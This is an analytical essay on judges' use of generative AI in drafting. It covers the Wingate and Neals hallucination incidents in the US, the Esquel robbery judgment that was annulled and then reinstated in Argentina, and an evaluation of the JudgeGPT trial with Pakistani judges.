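In July Ben Cooper, a law professor at the University of Mississippi, told Mississippi Today that plausible but unreal details were a hallmark of AI use in a judge's chambers. "But I can't prove it and I don't know that anyone can," he added. The attorney general's office could not make Wingate answer, because under the 1941 *Morgan* ruling a losing party ordinarily cannot question a judge about how he reached a decision.

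On 6 October Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate and to Julien Neals, the New Jersey judge who had withdrawn an opinion on the same day as Wingate. Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October in a letter to the director of the federal courts' administrative office, who was to forward it to Grassley.

A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket, and had entered nothing confidential. Drafts normally went through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results the clerks verified, but someone had posted an early draft that had gone through none of it. The root cause was "a lapse in human oversight". Wingate explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not a mistake in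 the core legal reasoning or the result.

Much of this is plausible. Clerks do write rough drafts, and errors in a draft do no harm until somebody publishes it. It is also fair to blame the people who should have checked the draft, since the tool could not have docketed it by itself. Wingate accepted in the letter that he is responsible for ensuring that the cases he cites are real.

The replacement order is harder to explain this way. If the only mistake had been to post the wrong version, chambers could have posted the right one, with its citations already checked. Instead, Wingate signed a new version on the day the state complained, and it cited a case, *Cousins*, that does not exist. Either this version also missed the usual review, or nobody looked up the case during it. The letter does not mention *Cousins*, although the press had been asking about it since July.

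Wingate's description of the clerk's task does not fit the errors well. A summary of the docket would not contain eleven organisations that had filed nothing, or sworn statements that were never on the docket. Perplexity may have drawn on other material or made these details up, or the clerk may have added some of them. Wingate did not say which, and nobody has published the clerk's prompts or the tool's output. The letter therefore establishes that a clerk used AI on the draft, but not that the tool caused any particular error.

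Wingate also did not say whether he had read the order before it was issued. He had presided over a hearing in the case less than four weeks earlier. A judge who remembered who was suing might have noticed from the draft alone that eleven of the twelve plaintiffs it listed were not parties to the case. His phrase "human oversight" could refer to his own reading or only to his clerks', and the corrective measures he described mostly concern the clerks.

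### What a second clerk would catch

Wingate told Grassley that a second law clerk now reviews every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff also print all the cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final draft. He did not say that the second clerk must read the complaint or the evidence. The table compares the July errors with the checks he described, based on what each check involves.

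| Error in the July order | Where a reviewer would find it | Citation-checking software | Printed cases | Second clerk reading only the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven plaintiffs and two defendants with no part in the case | The complaint | No | No | Only from memory of the case |
| Four phrases that are not in the law | The text of House Bill 1193 | Possibly | No | Only from memory of the law |
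| Four missing sworn statements | The exhibits | No | No | No |
| Unsupported claims about universities | The complaint and exhibits | No | No | No |
| The nonexistent *Cousins* case | A legal database | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |

Printing the cases is a good safeguard against invented precedents, since a case that does not exist, such as *Cousins*, cannot be printed. It also lets the judge quickly compare quotations with the real rulings. But most of the July errors concerned facts, parties and the wording of a statute, which the judge cannot check against printed cases. A second clerk would catch those errors only by reviewing the case file, and Wingate did not make clear whether anyone has that job. It was equally unclear before the reform, because he mentioned several levels of review but specified only a check of citations.

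The injunction, issued four weeks after the faulty order, contains an error that hints at how the new routine worked in practice. It cites a 2022 Supreme Court ruling, *Kennedy v. Bremerton*, as starting on page 507 of volume 597 of the Court's reports, then quotes the same ruling and gives the starting page as 207. Such slips are common, and this one misled nobody, but a clerk with the printed ruling in hand should have seen it. Wingate wrote that he had introduced the measures "immediately", but they may not yet have been in force, or the clerk may have attached the cases without comparing them closely with the draft.

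None of these checks is designed to catch omissions. If the first clerk's AI summary had left out a statement that helped the state, the second clerk would have had no citation pointing to it.

### The appeal

The state appealed. At the hearing, one appeal judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Texas and Louisiana, threw out the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case to another judge.

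*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Judge Jerry Smith's opinion described "extraordinarily grave errors". Smith called the proceedings a "botch job" and wrote that Wingate had issued "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". The court calls taking a case away from a judge an extraordinary power. It has two tests for when to use it, and Smith found that this case met both. One colleague joined the opinion. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contained the orders.

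The panel did not decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, though it spent ten pages of its opinion telling the next judge how to read the law. It also did not punish Wingate. Robinson contrasts this with the treatment of lawyers, who can be fined and referred to their professional body for filing invented citations.

Much of the harm fell on the plaintiffs, who had produced witnesses in person and had not written the faulty order. After fourteen months they lost the injunction, so the state can now enforce the law while the case goes on. They might have lost it even if the July order had been flawless, because the majority also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents. But the invented material in the AI-assisted draft gave the court a reason to doubt everything that came after it.

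The appeal judge's question recalls the first *Morgan* case, in which Chief Justice Hughes made deference to an official's findings depend on the official having personally considered the evidence. The July order was evidence that nobody had checked its findings against the case file.

Suspicion of AI use can also go too far. Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent," had manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. Wingate's letter describes a clerk using a tool on one early draft, not an AI agent deciding what the law meant. Once a judge admits to one AI-assisted order, critics can blame AI for his other mistakes too, and he cannot easily show that they were his own.

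The panel could examine the original order only because the state had attached a copy to its July 2025 motion. In a footnote, the judges said they were "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that it had. Wingate removed the order because people without lawyers might cite it by mistake. Marking it as superseded, as the state had requested, would have dealt with that risk and kept the evidence on the docket.

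### An intern's research and a lawyer's draft

Neals's case had a different cause. In a letter quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, he blamed a law school intern who had used ChatGPT for legal research on a case about the company CorMedix. The opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained invented quotations from them. Neals wrote that the intern had told nobody and had broken both his chambers' rule against generative AI and the law school's policy. The ban he has since imposed on his staff repeats the chambers' rule, which had not stopped the intern from using ChatGPT.

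A ban that staff don't follow can even weaken review, because a judge who believes that no one in chambers uses AI has less reason to look up a quotation in an intern's research. Wingate's clerk, by contrast, apparently broke no rule against the tool. The remedy in both chambers is to look up the sources, regardless of who did the research. The errors in Neals's opinion concerned case law, so printed copies of the cases would probably have exposed them.

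In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, the unchecked text came from outside the court. The wife asked a trial judge to reopen the divorce, arguing that she had not received proper notice of it. The judge refused and signed an order that the husband's lawyer had apparently prepared. The order relied on two cases that do not exist. When the wife pointed this out on appeal, the husband's lawyer filed a brief with more citations that were either invented or irrelevant. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeals court suspected that AI had produced the fake cases but did not establish that it had.

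In *Anderson*, the Supreme Court worried that a winning lawyer may exaggerate. *Shahid* adds the risk that the lawyer has not checked her own draft. No rule about AI use in chambers would have helped, because the judge's staff may never have used an AI tool. The judge could have found the problem by looking up two citations.

### Why the errors came to light

The errors in the Mississippi order stood for two days before the state's lawyers reported them. The lawyers knew who the parties were and had a strong reason to read an order against their client line by line. In Georgia, too, the losing party pointed out the errors. *The Volokh Conspiracy*'s account of the two judges' letters ends by advising litigants to check every adverse decision for invented material, because checking costs less than an appeal.

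That advice is sensible for people with lawyers, but a tenant representing herself may not know how to look up a precedent and may assume that a court's citations are real. Lawyers don't always catch false citations either. The Mississippi Free Press reports in *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case* that lawyers on both sides of a contract dispute in northern Mississippi cited invented authorities, and Judge Sharion Aycock had to raise the matter herself. If she had copied either side's brief into a ruling, the other side might not have caught the fake citations.

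The state's lawyers were best at spotting errors about their own case. They pointed out the wrong parties and the missing statements but not *Cousins*, which journalists then questioned. In a less prominent lawsuit, neither lawyers nor journalists might catch a mistake. The federal courts' administrative office told Grassley that it does not systematically track such incidents nationally, so the known cases are a minimum.

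Some errors would not have led to a motion to correct. Suppose the clerk's draft had named the right parties, quoted the law accurately and cited only real cases, but had left out the state's evidence about the federal funding its schools might lose. The state would have noticed, but it could not have called the omission an "indisputable" inaccuracy. It would have had to argue on appeal that Wingate had weighed the evidence badly, and appeal courts defer to a judge's findings. Nobody would have had grounds to ask whether an AI tool had written the summary, so Grassley would have had no reason to send his letter.

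## The Esquel conviction and whether AI drafting makes a judgment void

The Fifth Circuit took the Mississippi case away from Wingate because of false statements in his orders. In October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, a town in Argentine Patagonia, annulled a robbery conviction because the trial judge had used AI on part of his reasons and the appeal judges could not tell how much of the thinking was his. Five months later the highest court of Chubut, the province that includes Esquel, reversed that decision. The two courts disagreed about whether an appeal should test only the reasons a judge gives or also how the judge produced them.

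### A leftover line in a robbery judgment

In November 2023 someone broke a window of a flat in Esquel, climbed in and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. Police copied footage from cameras at three nearby addresses. An officer who watched it recognised Raúl Amelio Payalef and a grey Renault Clio like the one he usually drove. A forensic expert compared the footage with photographs of Payalef, his work clothes and his car. The images did not allow a full forensic comparison, but the expert reported a close resemblance. A union representative, Payalef's nephew and a company driver testified for the defence that Payalef had been working near another town.

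Payalef's lawyer challenged both the footage and the expert's report. He said he had never seen formal records of how police copied the footage, and that the report was dated five days after the date given in the notice to the defence. He also argued that a resemblance proves little in a town where, he said, 43% of people are of Mapuche descent.

Judge Carlos Richeri, sitting alone, rejected these objections and convicted Payalef. On 4 June 2025 he signed a written judgment sentencing Payalef to two and a half years in prison. In Part IV he explains why he accepted both pieces of evidence. A line just above that part's heading reads, in English, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste." The appeal judges quote this line in the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025).

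The lawyer's appeal did not mention the line. The appeal judges found it when they turned to Part IV to deal with his complaint about the evidence. Richeri had been a prosecutor on a cybercrime team and taught courses on digital evidence, according to the AI Incident Database's *Report 6344* (2025), a translated newspaper article.

### The appeal chamber's case for annulment

The three appeal judges each wrote an opinion, and all voted to annul. Martín Zacchino first considered whether a human assistant might have written the line, but Richeri had no such staff, and the line was in the "neutral" Spanish common in chatbots, with *tienes* where an Argentine would normally write *tenés*. Zacchino accepted that the line alone could not void the judgment, because Chubut's courts allow judges to use generative AI.

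He then went through its wording. "Re-edited" might mean harmless tidying, but the names in Part IV suggested that Richeri had typed personal details into an outside system. "Without citations" meant that someone had asked the chatbot to leave out the sources, so a reader could not check whether they were real or relevant. "Copy and paste" showed that some of the text came from the chatbot, but not how much. Zacchino could not tell whether Richeri had used the chatbot to organise his own writing or had given it the facts and adopted its legal solution.

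Hernán Dal Verme reasoned that this doubt was enough to annul the judgment because Chubut's procedural code requires judges to give reasons and does not accept dogmatic assertions in their place. He treated Part IV as dogmatic assertion because nobody knew who had done the reasoning and the sources were gone. Part IV also mattered to the result, since it upheld the two main pieces of evidence against Payalef.

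Argentine law gives a convicted person the right to a full review by a second court. Dal Verme thought this right meant little if the defendant could not find out how the first court had reached its view. He asked, for example, whether the chatbot had information about Payalef's earlier convictions for property crimes and whether this had biased its answer.

Carina Estefanía, who wrote the leading opinion, added that only a judge appointed by law may decide a case. In her view, Richeri had at the very least failed to supervise the tool properly by signing a text that still contained the chatbot's remark. Estefanía searched for precedents and found Neals's withdrawn CorMedix opinion, but no case in which a judge had used an AI assistant to write the reasons.

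Part of this argument would hold even for a more careful judge. Deference depends on the judge having worked through the case, as in the first *Morgan* ruling. A chatbot can write plausible reasons for almost any result in seconds. If a judge may have used one, well-written reasons are a weaker sign to an appeal court that anyone weighed the evidence.

But the chamber overstated the grounds for suspecting that the chatbot decided the point. "Re-edited" implies an earlier version of Part IV, which may have been Richeri's own text. He had also announced his verdict in court before issuing the written judgment, saying then that both pieces of evidence were valid. He seems to have decided the outcome before drafting the reasons. Dal Verme checked the record of that hearing for an explanation that might save Part IV and found only the conclusion. The judge in *Anderson* had at least given his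 main reasons before the drafting began.

The chamber ordered a new trial before a different judge. No new sentence could be longer than the first, and the prosecution could not play the camera footage, which it had failed to play at the original trial. Payalef had asked for an acquittal, so this was only a partial win, but he would have faced a weaker case.

### The high court's reversal

The prosecutors challenged the annulment. On 13 March 2026, five judges at the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut overturned it and sent Payalef's appeal to a new panel (*Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*).

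The high court began with the procedural code, which allows a court to annul a judgment only if an irregularity has substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. It found that uncertainty about how a judge wrote a decision does not meet that standard. An appeal court checks whether the stated reasons are rational, sufficient and consistent. How the judge arrived at them is part of deliberation, which the code makes secret. The high court treated AI tools as the same kind of aid as the books and precedents judges consult and the discussions they have with academics. It held that a judge who had to account for every source used or discarded would lose the freedom to decide. It therefore concluded that the chamber should have accepted that the reasons belonged to the judge who gave the verdict.

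The high court also had to interpret its own rules on AI, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025* (2025). It had adopted them two months before Richeri signed his judgment, and all five judges who reversed the annulment had taken part in adopting them. The rules allow AI to help with ideas and drafts but forbid judges to delegate decisions to it. They require trained staff to review everything it produces before using it in a case, and they call for removing personal data.

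Estefanía had held that the principles of transparency and supervision also require judges to record their use of AI in the judgment. The directives mention transparency as a general aim but contain no such instruction, and they set no penalty for breaking any of their rules. The high court held that the directives bind judges as a professional duty but add nothing to the code's grounds for annulment. This reading fits the text better. The chamber had a stronger basis for finding that Richeri had broken the review rule, because anyone who had properly reviewed Part IV in its final form would have deleted the chatbot's remark.

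A criminal appeal court in Morón, near Buenos Aires, took a similar approach when it found that a lawyer had written an appeal with generative AI and left fragments of the exchange in it. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reports that the court ruled that using AI was not in itself a ground for nullity, and that the consequences depended on the quality of the arguments and on any harm.

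The high court's approach also leaves fewer AI-assisted rulings open to doubt. In the neighbouring province of Río Negro, whose AI protocol Chubut used as a model, administrative courts wrote 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings with AI assistance in the first half of 2026, according to BarilocheOpina's *el 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026). If those courts keep no record of what they asked the tool to do, the Esquel chamber's reasoning would put thousands of their rulings in doubt.

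The reversal left open whether Payalef was guilty. The chamber had annulled the judgment without examining his complaints about the evidence, so nine months after his conviction no appeal court had ruled on them. The high court required the new panel to rule on them and to follow the high court's view of AI and annulment.

The chamber had also referred Richeri's conduct to the high court for possible discipline. The legal scholar Giammalva Bonfigli (2026) points out in *Copiar y pegar* that the reversal left that referral in place. In November 2026 the provincial judicial council closed a complaint from three lawyers accusing Richeri of poor performance in office. Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026) reports that the council's investigator found no evidence to justify removal proceedings or any sanction. Richeri is due to preside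 over another criminal trial in April and May 2027, according to Diario Jornada's *Caso Aonikenk* (2026).

### What a defendant could prove

Under the high court's test, Payalef needs to show a fault in the reasons themselves, and Part IV contains one he could use. It criticises the defence for failing to say what was wrong with the video evidence "presented and played" at the trial, but Zacchino noted in a footnote that nobody had played it. The prosecution had offered the recordings as evidence, and the court had heard only what the officer and the expert said about them.

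Either the chatbot or Richeri may have made the mistake. Which one did hardly matters for the appeal, because Payalef's lawyer had complained that the judge convicted without seeing the footage, and this part of the judgment assumes that the court had seen it. A judge who reviewed only the draft would probably miss the error, unless they remembered the trial.

Payalef would still have to show that the error harmed him. The prosecution could answer that both witnesses described the footage in court and that his lawyer could question them. Payalef could reply that the judge relied on their opinion that the man on camera looked like him, without looking at the footage himself. That argument is respectable and does not depend on AI. The high court nevertheless found no concrete harm in the case. It did not mention the footage, and no appeal court had yet examined Part IV on its merits.

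Showing that the chatbot had made the decision would be much harder. Payalef would need the prompts and replies, with their timestamps, and only Richeri and the company that runs the chatbot are likely to have them. The high court held that a judge does not have to account for such material, though it also insisted that human control over AI must be "real, critical and prior" to the ruling. A defendant who suspects there was no such control has almost no way to prove it on appeal, so enforcement depends on the court's disciplinary powers.

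The high court's defenders can fairly question whether a defendant has lost anything if the evidence is sufficient and the reasons are sound. Reviewing the process would also invite the kind of questioning that the 1941 *Morgan* ruling prevented. A new trial would burden other people, including the couple whose flat the burglar entered, who might have to testify again.

That defence works best when the evidence points clearly one way. In Payalef's case, a judge had to weigh a resemblance on camera against three alibi witnesses, and a competent writer could have produced acceptable reasons for either verdict. Payalef was entitled to have a judge choose between them. If a judge left that choice to a chatbot, an appeal court that examined only the reasons might find nothing wrong.

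The chamber's test would catch such a judge only if some trace remained. Estefanía and Zacchino both acknowledged that without the leftover line they would not have known that Richeri had used AI. Giammalva Bonfigli objects that the test detects carelessness rather than delegation, since a judge who delegates everything can delete the chatbot's remarks. The test could also unfairly void the judgment of someone who wrote every argument and then asked a chatbot to shorten the text, if one such line was left in.

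Still, traces are more common than one might expect. In Chile, Miranda Lozano's *Aquí tienes la parte considerativa y resolutiva* (2026) reported that nine rulings from different courts contained a chatbot's reply, copied word for word. A month earlier, the Santiago Court of Appeal had left the prompt in a published ruling on an unpaid promissory note. According to La Prensa Austral's *Escándalo en tribunales* (2026), the prompt told the model to act as an appeal judge and write the reasons for a judgment "[rejecting/upholding]" the appeal.

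Both options were still in the prompt, so we cannot tell from it whether a person had chosen the result before the model wrote the reasons. The prompt also contained detailed rules on length, spelling and linking words, according to Cooperativa.cl's *Eres un juez* (2026). The court's presidency demanded an explanation from the substitute *relator*, the staff drafter who had handled the case. The judges who signed the ruling had missed several lines of instructions that they should have noticed even in a quick reading of the draft.

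### The Colombian judge who published his questions

Giammalva Bonfigli describes T-323 of 2024, a case that Colombia's Constitutional Court chose to review because a judge had used AI. A mother had asked the courts to exempt her autistic son from charges for his therapy. An appeal judge ruled in the boy's favour and disclosed his use of ChatGPT 3.5 by including his questions and its answers in the judgment.

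The Constitutional Court asked the judge to explain himself. He said he had decided the case first and then used ChatGPT as one more working tool. The court accepted this and found that he had not delegated his function. It also said that a decision without a human judge's own assessment would be invalid, and warned that ChatGPT can invent rulings and that its answers are not a source of law.

This test depends on when the judge decided. It addresses the main worry, that the software made the choice, but the evidence of timing came from the judge. Giammalva Bonfigli points out that any judge can claim to have decided first, and that publishing the software's answers shows good faith without proving the order of events. Even a truthful judge may not notice how much an answer changed a half-formed view.

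Richeri could have offered somewhat better evidence than the Colombian judge that he reached his decision before using AI, because he announced his verdict in open court before issuing the written reasons. But he could also have consulted a chatbot before that hearing, and a court that applied the Colombian approach would have wanted to ask him whether he did. Chubut's high court ruled out such questioning when it held that a judge's deliberation is not open to review.

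The published questions also let anyone reading the Colombian judgment see what the judge had asked and compare the chatbot's answers with the law. Payalef's lawyer could do neither, because he had the text of Part IV but not the instructions behind it or the citations that someone had asked the chatbot to remove.

### Clerks, records and labels

Both the Esquel chamber and the Colombian court relied on the principle that only a lawfully appointed judge may decide a case. Giammalva Bonfigli considers this an incomplete argument against AI, because staff drafters write judgments for judges to sign and nobody seriously calls those judgments void.

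He considers three possible differences between a clerk and a chatbot: a clerk has a duty of confidentiality and can face discipline, a clerk knows the case file, and a judge may supervise a clerk more closely. He thinks none of these is decisive alone, because a clerk can be wrong and a busy judge can sign a clerk's draft unread. He also describes chatbots as working without the file, but Rodriguez's chambers gave their tool the case documents, which narrows the second difference.

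Together, though, the differences make it possible to find out what happened when a clerk wrote the draft. If a clerk wrote Part IV, a court investigating the judge could at least ask the clerk what the instructions were. If the judge used a chatbot privately, there is no such witness. Giammalva Bonfigli concludes that courts should worry less about who wrote a draft than about whether anyone can verify that the judge examined it critically.

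He goes too far when he applies this to Richeri and writes that the leftover line proves the judge exercised no critical control. It proves that nobody proofread the final version properly, but Richeri may have studied the chatbot's answer on his screen, agreed with it and then copied one line too many. The false statement about the footage is better evidence of poor checking, because it concerns the substance of Part IV.

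Giammalva Bonfigli proposes that judges tell the parties when they use AI and keep a record of the tool, their questions and its answers. Judges would also check the content and declare that they adopt the reasoning as their own. He concedes that this declaration would not prove that the judge had real control, and would only establish who is responsible if that control was missing. The record would be more useful because it could show whether a judge had asked the tool to shorten an existing text or to provide a solution. However, it would have gaps if judges decided what to save, and a judge using a private account could save nothing.

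Under the high court's ruling, such a record would not automatically help a defendant, because the judge's working materials would remain secret unless lawmakers or the court itself opened them to the parties, or at least to the appeal judges.

A simpler step is to label the document. In October 2026 the high court of La Pampa, another Argentine province, approved a protocol requiring judges and officials to identify documents they prepare with AI (*El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial*, El Diario de La Pampa, 2026). A label on Richeri's judgment would have given Payalef's lawyer a reason to check Part IV against the trial record, and he could have found the mistake about the footage by doing so.

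## The trial of JudgeGPT with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment with JudgeGPT, a chatbot the researchers built to search Pakistani case law and help judges with research and drafting. They tested it with 1,559 volunteers, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. An experiment of this size can show what happens when hundreds of judges use the same tool for months, which disputes over single rulings, like the one in Esquel, cannot. Districts with more judges trained to use JudgeGPT resolved more cases, 6.3% more at the median level of exposure. The researchers found no sign that decisions got worse, but their measures of decision quality could miss many of the errors that matter most for oversight.

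### Judges without clerks

At the end of 2024 Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases, 82% of them in trial courts. It has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union and 30 in England and Wales. Judges in its lower courts have no dedicated clerks, according to Dawn's *Judiciary*, so nobody else in chambers will have read the file if the judge hasn't.

Judges in the trial decided about 115 cases a month and spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing. That is about 36 minutes per case, though many cases presumably ended without a reasoned judgment.

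Some judges had already used commercial chatbots. Lower courts used AI for legal research in a 2023 injunction in Punjab and in a juvenile bail case, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI integration in Pakistan's criminal justice system* (2026). Mehmood explains in Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, that these chatbots often invented Pakistani case law.

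### How JudgeGPT finds case law

JudgeGPT uses retrieval-augmented generation, like Merlin, the tool in Rodriguez's experiment, so it fetches documents before it answers. A language model without retrieval answers from patterns in its training data and can produce a plausible name for a case that does not exist.

JudgeGPT's library holds 943 statutes and 128,292 court opinions dating from 1900 to 2024. The researchers cut each document into passages of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 750 words. Neighbouring passages share 128 tokens, so a sentence near a cut keeps some of its context.

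When a judge types a question, JudgeGPT chooses search terms and ranks the passages with BM25, a standard keyword formula. BM25 gives a passage points for each search term it contains and adds them up. In its usual form, the points for one term are:

points = IDF × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times the term occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. The settings k and b are often 1.2 and 0.75; Mehmood and colleagues do not report theirs. IDF stands for inverse document frequency, which gives rare words more weight:

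IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

N is the number of passages in the library and n is the number that contain the term. Since JudgeGPT's passages are nearly all the same length, L is close to 1, and with the usual settings the first formula simplifies to IDF × 2.2f ÷ (f + 1.2). A word that occurs once in a passage adds its full IDF to the score. A second occurrence adds less than half that amount, and the total for the word never exceeds 2.2 times its IDF, however often it is repeated.

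Suppose a judge hearing a case like the tenant's searches a library of 1,000 passages for "eviction notice". "Eviction" occurs in 20 passages and has an IDF of 3.89, while "notice" occurs in 300 and has an IDF of 1.20.

| Invented passage | "eviction" | "notice" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on eviction for unpaid rent | 2 times | 1 time | 6.55 |
| B, on notice of a company meeting | 0 times | 10 times | 2.36 |
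| C, on a late notice to a tenant | 0 times | 1 time | 1.20 |

Passage C is the closest to the tenant's case, but it comes last because the judge who wrote it used "ejectment", an older word for eviction. JudgeGPT could avoid this mistake by adding "ejectment" to the search terms, but BM25 itself matches words regardless of their meaning. The formula also doesn't take into account which court gave a ruling or whether a higher court later overruled it.

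JudgeGPT sends the judge's question and the ten highest-scoring passages, totaling about 10,000 tokens, to a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The model also receives hidden instructions to "only cite cases given to you". The answer has footnotes that the judge can click to read the cited passages.

This design offers good protection against invented precedents, because a judge can check a citation in seconds. Elliott Ash, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that the way to fix hallucinations was to attach models to a tool that can search and verify sources, not just to build more intelligent models. In an early registration of the trial, Ash and Mehmood described the system, especially with the training, as "protected against plagiarism, hallucination, and providing false citations". The 2026 paper does not report how often JudgeGPT invented or misdescribed a case. According to the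 paper, the model draws on its general training as well as the ten passages, so part of an answer may have no source in the library.

### Precision and recall

A footnote lets the judge check what the search found, but not what it missed. Irrelevant results lower a search's *precision*, the share of returned documents that are relevant, while missed documents lower its *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the search returned.

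Suppose 40 passages in the library bear on the tenant's appeal. JudgeGPT returns ten, and eight of them are relevant. Precision is 80% (8 of 10) and recall is 20% (8 of 40). The judge opens the footnotes, finds that most of the passages are relevant and reasonably concludes that the search worked, because nothing on the screen indicates that it missed 32 others.

Even a perfect search would have returned only ten of the 40, a recall of 25%. This may do no harm, since many rulings repeat the same rule and a judge needs only the ones that settle the point. But if one of the 32 contains an exception for notices that arrive late, the tenant may lose because the search missed it. Several of the ten passages may also be neighbouring pieces of one long judgment, so the list may cover fewer than ten rulings.

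A judge can improve recall by searching again in different words, or by asking for rulings that favour the other side. But the judge must first suspect that the first list was incomplete, and the losing party's brief is often the best reason to suspect it. Mehmood and colleagues do not report precision or recall for JudgeGPT, and the recall of the manual searches it replaced is also unknown. A judge searching by hand, with a thousand pending cases and no clerk, may well have missed more than 32 passages.

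### Three forms of access and training

The experiment had three arms. In the largest, 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on using it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the 182 judges in the control group took the general course without JudgeGPT. The first arm was much larger than the others because Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy, which ran the programme with the researchers, wanted more judges to have the tool and the training.

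The JudgeGPT course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, with assignments and a final project. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check answers against the sources. The control group took a general course on legal research tools and machine learning, including the limits and biases of AI. Both courses offered certificates, and a place at a symposium in Zurich for the most engaged 1% of judges, so the two groups had similar incentives to take part.

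The judges did not all start together, which affects what the results can show:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 487 | Yes | JudgeGPT | March 2024 |
| 2 | 492 | Yes | JudgeGPT | September 2024 |
| 3A | 218 | Yes | JudgeGPT | February 2025 |
| 3B | 180 | Yes | General | February 2025 |
| 3C | 182 | No | General | February 2025 |

Training led judges to use JudgeGPT much more. Compared with the control group, judges who took the JudgeGPT course logged in about 56 more times and sent 212 more prompts, while those who had the tool but took only the general course logged in about 10 more times and sent 25 more prompts. Courses were randomly assigned in the 2025 groups, so this is good evidence that access alone does little to increase use.

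Before the trial, only about a quarter of judges were familiar with language models, but in the follow-up survey 55% of the control group reported using AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The JudgeGPT course raised the share of judges using AI this often by 13 percentage points. The survey therefore largely compares judges who had a specialised tool and training with judges who had only the chatbots they found themselves.

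Use also fell after the trial. In March 2025, as the last courses were running, 692 people logged in to JudgeGPT. In May 2026, only 234 did, out of 1,531 registered accounts, a few of which belonged to staff. Judges may have moved to newer commercial models or lost interest; the researchers don't say which.

### From judges to districts

The judiciary publishes case totals for districts, not for individual judges. The researchers therefore calculated what share of each district's judges belonged to Group 1. In an invented district with 20 judges, four of them in Group 1, the exposure is 20%. They then asked whether resolved cases rose more between 2021–2023 and 2024 in districts with higher exposure:

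cases resolved = β × exposure (2024 only) + district effect + year effect + controls

The district effect absorbs lasting differences, such as Lahore being busier than a mountain district, and the year effect absorbs changes that affected the whole country. The controls are the numbers of sitting judges and vacant posts. With all of these included, β is 9,239, the estimated number of extra cases a district would resolve each year if exposure went from zero to 100%. At the median exposure of 20%, the gain is 1,848 cases, or 6.3% of the average of 29,201 cases per district. The median district resolves only 11,731 cases a year, so the same gain there would be a rise of nearly 16%.

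The move from judges to districts weakens the experiment. The latest case totals are for 2024, before the general course began, so the 6.3% figure does not come from comparing the three arms. The researchers cannot separate the tool's effect from that of the course or the extra motivation of judges hoping for a certificate.

Group 2 was originally meant to be the control group for 2024. *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), a design document from April of that year, scheduled these judges to get access in November. By October, an updated version, also titled *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), gave the date as September. Both groups therefore had JudgeGPT for the last part of 2024, often in the same districts, and some of the gain credited to Group 1 may belong to Group 2.

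Volunteering is a more serious problem. The volunteers who started in March 2024 were chosen at random, but judges chose whether to volunteer. If ten judges signed up in one district and two in another of the same size, the first would have about five judges in Group 1 and the second about one. The comparison would then partly be between a district with many keen judges and one with few. If keen districts also worked harder on their backlogs in 2024, the formula would count that work as an effect of JudgeGPT. A cleaner test, which the published controls do not provide, would compare districts with the same share of volunteers but, by chance, different shares of judges in Group 1.

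Pakistan's district courts closed 1.8 million cases in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024. The year effect controls for the national rise, but not for any extra rise in districts that were keener on JudgeGPT. A 6% gain is hard to isolate when the total rises by about half in a year.

In their checks, Mehmood and colleagues found that exposure was not significantly related to earlier caseloads or numbers of judges, and that high-exposure districts had not been pulling ahead before 2024. The result stayed positive when they left out any one region, and it was far larger than those they got by reshuffling the assignments 1,000 times. Using the number of trained judges instead of their share gave a positive but much less certain result. Exposure is supposed to be a fraction, but the summary statistics list a maximum of 48 without explanation.

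The size of the effect also raises doubts. The researchers calculate that each trained judge resolved 38.5 more cases a month, a third more than before. That comes to about 350 extra cases over 40 weeks, but trained judges sent only a little over 200 prompts each. JudgeGPT would have had to produce more than one extra resolved case per prompt, on average. This could happen if judges reused templates for routine orders many times, but it suggests that the true gain is smaller or that something else contributed to it.

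David Autor, an economist at MIT, told IEEE Spectrum that the 6.3% gain was credible and would probably grow as judges used the tool more. Some gain seems likely, given how much time research had taken. But the randomisation supports the findings on use much better than it supports this number.

### Appeals as a measure of quality

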